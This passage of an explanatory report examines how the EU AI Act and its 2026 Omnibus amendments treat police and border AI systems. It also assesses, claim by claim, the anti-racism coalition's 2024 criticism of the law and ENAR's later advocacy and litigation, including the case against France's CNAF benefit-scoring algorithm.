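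**Urgent use before approval.** A high-risk system normally has to pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before anyone uses it. Article 46 lets a supervisor waive the assessment temporarily for exceptional reasons such as public security. In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities can start using the system without the waiver and request it during or after use, "without undue delay". If the supervisor refuses, they must stop using the system and discard the results. Recital 130 justifies the exception by the need to get new technology quickly when lives or public security are at stake. The exception makes sense after an earthquake or an attack, but Article 46 sets no deadline in hours for the request, unlike the emergency rule for live biometric identification.

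The December 2022 letter had objected to a clause exempting AI in the EU's large-scale IT systems, such as Eurodac. The final Act covers these AI components, but under Article 111(1) any in service before 2 August 2027 have until 31 December 2030 to comply. The Act's bans already apply to these databases. Recital 177 cites legal certainty, time to adapt and continuity of use. It presents the 2030 deadline as a concession to public accountability, since most older AI is exempt from the Act until someone changes its design significantly.

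### What the AI Omnibus changed

The high-risk rules for policing and migration were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission first proposed delaying them until technical standards were ready, or until December 2027 at the latest (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). The final law sets fixed dates instead. The European Union justified the delay by saying that the standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were not ready in time.

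| Date | What applies to police and border authorities |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans |
| 2 August 2027 | Last day before which AI in the large EU databases must be in service to get the long transition |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for new systems under Annex III |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk rules for public authorities' older systems |
| 31 December 2030 | Rules for older AI in the large EU databases |

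The 16-month delay also changes which systems count as old. A system that enters the market by 1 December 2027 now counts as old, as do later copies of the same model. If the design stays the same, a public authority has until August 2030 to comply. So a police force could buy a crime-scoring product in 2029 that first went on sale in 2027, and use it for months before the high-risk duties apply.

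Some of the changes could help people affected by police AI. A new Article 4a lets authorities that use AI, not just developers of high-risk systems, process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. They may do so only when other data won't work, and must protect the data and delete it afterwards. The article refers especially to systems whose "data outputs influence inputs for future operations", which describes the feedback loop in predictive policing. It removes one legal obstacle to the audits that Williams and Kind suggested, but it doesn't require anyone to carry them out, and it can't help where the police have no data on ethnicity.

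The Omnibus also rewrote Article 77, which gives equality bodies and other rights watchdogs access to documents about AI systems. They now send their requests to the supervisor, which must obtain the documents from the police or the developer if necessary. They can still ask the police directly where other laws allow it. Article 77 requests are one of the few ways anyone outside government can get information about systems in the closed register, although the watchdog must first suspect that a system exists.

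The Commission had wanted to abolish registration for systems whose developers declare them not to be high-risk. Legislators kept the duty but cut two items from the form: the reasons for that judgement and the countries where the system is available. Police and border systems were already exempt from giving reasons, so the only change for them is that they no longer have to list the countries.

The Omnibus added bans on AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent and on AI that produces child sexual abuse material. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban on child sexual abuse material has an exception that covers authorities investigating crime.

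### Five tools under the rules

Suppose a coastal country's police and border authorities want to use five AI tools, none of them exclusively for national security. The table shows how the Act treats each tool once the high-risk rules apply.

| Tool | Status | Can the public learn of it through the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Score for how likely a person is to offend | Banned if it relies solely on profiling or personal traits; otherwise high-risk (point 6) | No, closed register |
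| Map of likely burglaries | Not banned; normally unlisted | No, no registration |
| Lie detector for travellers | High-risk (point 7, and point 1 if it reads emotions or intentions from the face or voice) | No, closed register, but the traveller should normally be told |
| Forecast of how many migrants will arrive | Not banned; unlisted | No, no registration |
| Face matching in Eurodac | High-risk (point 7) | No, closed register, though the law governing Eurodac is public |

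The burglary map's classification is the least certain. Point 6 covers AI that assesses the characteristics of "groups" as well as individuals. If the map uses the incomes and benefits of an area's residents, as Amsterdam's does, a lawyer could argue that it assesses a group and is therefore high-risk. A map that uses only the dates and addresses of past burglaries would be hard to fit under point 6.

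For the lie detector, the duty to inform comes from Article 50(3), which has applied since August 2026 to any system that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. The article exempts systems that the law permits for detecting or investigating crime. A border force might rely on this exemption if it said it was looking for smugglers.

Migration forecasting software is not listed in Annex III because it predicts numbers rather than assessing individuals, so a coastguard could use it to stop boats without carrying out an impact assessment. Under Recital 60, governments should not use AI to get around their duties to refugees, but a recital creates no duty of its own. The coastguard would still have to obey asylum law when it met the boats.

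Face matching in Eurodac probably doesn't need the two-person check. The check applies only to remote identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, and an asylum seeker who sits for a photograph is actively involved. If police compared a picture from a street camera with the database, that would probably count as remote identification, and the check would apply unless another law removed it.

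The compliance deadline also depends, oddly, on when the face-matching component enters service. If it enters service in July 2027, it has until the end of 2030 to comply. If it does so in October 2027, it seems to miss that transition and fall under the August 2030 deadline for other public systems. If it does so in January 2028, it must comply from the first day.

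## What was ENAR's verdict, and does it hold up?

On 13 March 2024, the day Parliament gave the AI Act its final approval, the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition published a statement calling the law "a dangerous precedent" for migrants. ENAR's *A dangerous precedent* (2024) presents it as a joint statement and lists the coalition's members, 15 organisations, including ENAR, and three academics. #ProtectNotSurveil's *A dangerous precedent* (2024) contains the full text. The members wrote it collectively and attributed no passage to ENAR.

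It is the closest thing to an ENAR verdict on the Act, since ENAR's list of its AI news, as of November 2026, contains no other assessment of the final law. When ENAR speaks alone, its complaint is broader. ENAR's *The new EU Anti-Racism Strategy* (2026) calls policing, migration governance and security frameworks "central sites of structural racism" but does not mention the AI Act.

The coalition conceded that the Act "takes positive steps in other areas", but complained that it fails to protect people on the move and gives police, migration and national security authorities their own rules. Its statement did not discuss the ban on crime prediction, although ENAR had campaigned for such a ban since 2022 and it was one of the few police bans that the campaigners had partly won.

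A second assessment, Amnesty International's *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), followed on 3 April and does cover predictive policing. It has no list of signatories. It names eleven contributors, none of them from ENAR, and thanks "all the organisations in our coalition", so it would be wrong to present it as ENAR's view.

The April text is fairer to the Act. Its contributors say that campaigners persuaded legislators to make public authorities register their use of high-risk systems and assess the effect on fundamental rights. They call the partial bans "an important signal", but warn that the loopholes could make some surveillance look legitimate. They also object to the weak limits on searching recordings for faces, which the March statement does not mention. But they make their own mistake when they say that the ban on biometric categorisation applies only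 at work and in education, a limit that applies only to the ban on emotion recognition.

### The claims against the law

The marks below apply to the Act as amended in 2026.

| The coalition's claim in March 2024 | Mark |
|---|---|
| The bans do not extend to migration | Overstated, though the examples are accurate |
| The high-risk list omits biometric identification | Overstated |
| The high-risk list omits migration forecasting | Accurate |
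| AI in the EU's migration databases need not comply until 2030 | Simplified |
| Companies may export systems that the EU bans | Accurate |
| Police and migration authorities escape public registration | Accurate |
| National security is "in essence a blanket exemption" | Overstated |
| The Act creates "a parallel legal framework" | Simplified |

The coalition gave three examples of what the Act fails to ban: discriminatory risk assessment of migrants, forecasts that help authorities carry out pushbacks (forcing people back over a border without hearing their claims), and emotion recognition at borders. All three are largely right, but some bans still bind border authorities. A border force that picked out likely smugglers purely from their age, nationality and car would break the ban on crime prediction, and one that used software to guess travellers' religion from their faces would break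 the ban on biometric categorisation. The April wording, that none of the bans "meaningfully apply" to migration, is more defensible, since most of what border authorities want to predict isn't crime.

The coalition also wrote that the Act "even encourages" dangerous systems. Defenders of the Act have a good answer, because Annex III lists police and migration systems only "in so far as their use is permitted" by other law. Recital 63 also states that high-risk status does not make a system lawful, and gives polygraphs and emotion recognition as examples. A border force that wants to use a lie detector therefore still needs a legal basis in another law, though this is a weaker safeguard in a country whose parliament is willing to pass one.

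The coalition was wrong to say that the Act's high-risk list, Annex III, omits biometric identification. Point 1 covers remote systems, and point 7 covers systems used in migration and border control. The April contributors narrowed the complaint to "non-remote" identification. That would be right for police, because neither point 1 nor point 6 covers software that identifies a suspect from fingerprints taken at the station. But they were writing about migration, where point 7 covers non-remote systems too.

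The March statement also says the list leaves out fingerprint scanners. A scanner that only takes an image of a finger may not contain any AI. If AI then searches Eurodac to identify the person, point 7 applies.

The coalition was right about forecasting tools, and could have pressed the point harder, because Parliament had put them on the high-risk list in June 2023 and negotiators later removed them. High-risk status would have allowed the forecasts while requiring some documentation and an impact assessment. The usual defence, that forecasts don't assess individuals and that reception services need them to prepare beds, is therefore a good argument against a ban but not against high-risk status.

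The coalition's sentence about the databases is too simple, because the 2030 deadline covers only their older AI components and doesn't delay the bans. In practice, though, it may prove close to the truth. The visitor-screening system ETIAS is due to launch at the end of 2026, according to an April 2026 notice in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*. Any AI in service from the launch would have about four years before the high-risk duties apply. Defenders can reply that the databases have their own laws on access, data protection and supervision. But according to the same notice, even Frontex, the EU's border agency, has raised concerns about whether ETIAS complies with data protection law.

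The Act's bans don't cover exports, because Article 2 applies the Act to developers who put AI on the market or into service in the EU. A Paris company that makes software to infer people's religion from their faces could therefore sell it to police outside the EU, but not to the French police. The April contributors add that exported high-risk systems don't need the Act's safeguards either. The best reply is that export control is a separate field, in which the EU's rules on "dual-use" goods can require a licence for surveillance technology if there is a risk that the buyer will use it for repression. But a national authority decides on each licence, so the control is weaker than a ban.

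Police and migration authorities register most of their high-risk AI systems in a section of the register that the public cannot read. The coalition described this correctly but overstated the effect when it claimed that it would be "impossible" for affected people, campaigners and journalists to know where authorities use AI. They can still request documents, read procurement notices and go to court, although these take far longer than checking a public register and are easier for people who already know what to ask for.

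Supervisors can read the closed section, which is the main argument in its defence. But Amnesty International notes that an authority may not have to notify them of its fundamental rights impact assessment when it has exceptional reasons of public security.

The coalition wrote that governments could exempt "any activity they deem relevant" to national security. The exemption is narrower than that, because the word "exclusively" in Article 2(3) keeps ordinary policing under the Act. It is still "blanket" for the systems it covers, because neither the bans nor the high-risk duties apply to them.

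The April contributors quote the limit correctly ("solely") and make a better argument. They say that the EU treaties don't justify such a broad exemption and that the Court of Justice requires governments to justify exceptions case by case. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about telecoms companies storing their customers' data, the Court did hold that invoking national security does not in itself release a government from EU law. Defenders can answer that legislators are free to limit what a law covers, and that the AI Act's exemption expressly applies to companies as well as to the state, which probably leaves judges less room to narrow it. But this doesn't address the practical worry that nobody outside government has a clear way to check whether the national security label is being used honestly.

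The Act does set special rules for police and border AI, but calling them a "parallel framework" overstates how separate they are. The special rules include the closed register, the option of dropping the two-person check on matches, and emergency use before approval. Statewatch's *Cop out* groups police, border, asylum and criminal justice uses together as "security AI", which is a reasonable description of how the Act treats them. But police must still follow most of the high-risk rules that apply to employers and schools, and the ban on live biometric identification applies only to law enforcement.

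The coalition's strongest claim, that the exemptions "codify impunity for the unfettered use of surveillance technology", is the hardest to defend. The exemptions don't amount to impunity, because Article 85 lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach complain to the supervisor. ENAR could file a complaint itself, although the April assessment wrongly says that public interest groups cannot. The protection is still weak, because the supervisor doesn't have to rule in the complainant's favour or pay compensation, and most of the duties on police have yet to start.

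### What the Act's defenders say

In November 2024, during a UN General Assembly debate on people of African descent, the EU presented the Act as part of its response to the risks of AI. The *EU Statement* (2024), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), says the law aims to foster "trustworthy and human-centric AI". A stronger defence is that the EU chose binding rules while most regulators have issued ethics guidelines and other non-binding recommendations, as the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. That counts against the charge of impunity but not against the complaint about migrants, because the binding rules may not cover the forecast used to keep them out.

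EDRi, one of the coalition's leading members, later described the law more warmly. *One year of the AI Act* (2025) calls it "an imperfect law", but also a landmark which shows that governments can draw red lines against the most harmful uses of AI. The coalition had reason to stress the Act's gaps in March 2024, when it had just lost most of its migration demands, but by 2025 EDRi was defending the Act against efforts to delay or weaken it and had reason to stress its merits.

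The Commission has promised to deal with racial bias as it puts the Act into effect. Agence Europe's *European Commission wants to strengthen application of law* reports that the Commission also planned a review of the Race Equality Directive in 2026, including how discrimination law applies to algorithms. This could help people who are turned down for a job or a flat by software. It would do less for people on a police list, because the directive doesn't list policing among the areas it covers.

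### Has harmful use continued?

The coalition predicted that authorities would keep testing, developing and deploying harmful AI while the Act took "between two to five years to enter into force". The timetable was wrong, since the Act entered into force within five months and its bans applied in less than a year. The prediction about harmful AI is harder to check because police forces don't publish lists of their tools.

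The most detailed evidence comes from *New Technology, Old Injustice* (Ferris and Lyall, 2025), which Statewatch, itself a member of the coalition, published in mid-2025. The study brings together research on police and criminal justice systems in Belgium, France, Germany and Spain. Partner groups, including AlgorithmWatch and the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, did the research in 2023 and 2024. They looked at how authorities developed the systems, what data went into them, what they produced and how officers used the results.

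Systems for predicting where crime will happen had been in use in all four countries. Some draw "hotspot" maps from old crime records, much as Amsterdam's software does. Others score a place by its surroundings, such as lighting, metro stations, fast-food outlets, café terraces, trees and benches. Ferris and Lyall see a similar risk of bias in both kinds. The risk is less obvious in the second kind, because these features are not crime records. But it arises if developers choose which features matter by looking at where the police recorded crime in the past, since those records partly reflect where the police patrolled.

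Person-based tools estimate who will offend or become a victim, and some try to detect false crime reports. The results can lead to police stops, home visits or detention, and influence sentencing and release from prison. Private companies supply many of the systems. For example, three of Germany's 16 states use software from the American company Palantir.

The study has several limits as a test of the coalition's prediction:

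- The researchers finished before the bans took effect in February 2025, so they could not see whether any police force stopped using a tool as a result.
- Statewatch chose the four countries partly because it knew that predictive systems were widespread there. The findings don't show how common they are in the rest of the EU.
- Much of the evidence on discrimination that Ferris and Lyall set out in their introduction concerns policing in general. They cite the French human rights ombudsman's finding that young men perceived as Black or Arab are 20 times more likely to be stopped than other people. This is a good reason to distrust the records that go into the software, but it doesn't measure what the software adds.

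Ferris and Lyall also report that most of the data-based and automated systems that European police and criminal justice authorities use are not AI, even under the AI Act's own definition, because they rely on classic statistical methods. This matters more to ENAR's verdict than any of the exemptions. A court might classify some of these systems differently, but for the rest neither the bans nor the high-risk duties apply, however "solely" or "exclusively" is interpreted. A police force could score people for their risk of offending with a simple points system and stay outside the Act. The coalition didn't raise this problem in its statement.

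So the prediction was probably right, though the study can't prove it. Police were already using such tools when the coalition made the prediction, the law allows many of them, and no enforcement against the rest was publicly known a year after the bans began. The research also weakens the coalition's claim about secrecy, because several organisations were able to find the systems, though it took them two years.

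### What ENAR did next

ENAR turned first to the people who might challenge these tools, holding a workshop on digital policing with the organisation Weaving Liberation in Hastière, Belgium, on 7 and 8 May 2024. ENAR's *Gathering against harmful Digital policing, planning for safety* reports more than 20 participants, including community organisers, lawyers and digital rights groups from France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Denmark and the UK. They discussed how to use the AI Act but concluded that no single instrument would be enough. They wanted to combine court cases with legal advice, education and organising in the communities concerned, and said campaigners needed to get better at using discrimination law against police technology. ENAR's later toolkit, *Contributions from social justice to the digital justice ecosystem*, encourages groups that work on other causes to join in.

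The network also defended the Act. In November 2025 it joined 126 other organisations in opposing the Commission's planned Digital Omnibus, which included the amendments to the AI Act. ENAR's *Forthcoming Digital Omnibus would mark point of no return* (2025) counts the Act among Europe's strongest digital rights protections. That description is hard to reconcile with "impunity", although a campaigner can oppose weakening a law that it already thinks is too weak. ENAR added a paragraph warning that deregulation would "further entrench racial inequalities online". That paragraph covered biased AI, poor moderation and hate speech, but did not mention the police or borders.

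ENAR also signed EDRi's *Open Letter Safeguard AI Act* (2026), dated 15 April, shortly before the final negotiations on the AI Omnibus. In it, some 40 organisations asked the EU institutions to reject the Omnibus entirely, partly because the Commission had produced no impact assessment and had not consulted the public properly. They objected to cuts in what developers must register when they decide that their own system isn't high-risk, and to limits on rights watchdogs' power to request documents directly from companies and public authorities.

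The second objection mattered more for policing, because the register's police entries were closed to the public anyway. The legislators passed the Omnibus with both changes. In the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they say the aim was to make compliance easier "without reducing the level of protection". That is fair for the existing police bans, which stayed intact, but postponing the high-risk duties by 16 months reduces protection in the meantime.

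ENAR's most concrete step was to join a court case, though it concerned welfare rather than policing. CNAF, the family branch of the French welfare system, uses an algorithm to give benefit recipients a suspicion score and choose whom to investigate. Each month the algorithm analyses data on more than 32 million people and calculates over 13 million scores. Fifteen organisations challenged it before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024. ENAR and nine others joined them in January 2026, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026).

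The plaintiffs want the court to ban the algorithm, citing data protection law and the principle of non-discrimination. They have some strong evidence. The French ombudsperson told the court that the algorithm discriminates, and the plaintiffs obtained an internal 2025 study in which they say CNAF admits this. Low income, unemployment and disability benefits all raise a person's score. CNAF had refused to release the source code, but published it on 15 January, five days before ENAR's announcement.

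The evidence on race is thinner. In *Strategic litigation against the CNAF's algorithm* (2026), ENAR says it is "strongly concerned" about the effect on racialised people and migrants, and lists foreigners, especially those from outside the EU, among the groups the algorithm apparently disadvantages. The paper gives no figures by ethnicity. The score could still harm racialised people indirectly if they are more likely to be poor or unemployed, but that would need evidence.

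The case resembles the one against SyRI, the Dutch benefit fraud system, which Sarah Chander cited as a precedent in ENAR's essay. La Quadrature du Net expected a hearing in spring 2026. It wants the French judges to refer the matter to the EU's Court of Justice, whose ruling would apply in every member state. It is uncertain how much a win would help against police software, because police work under separate data protection rules.
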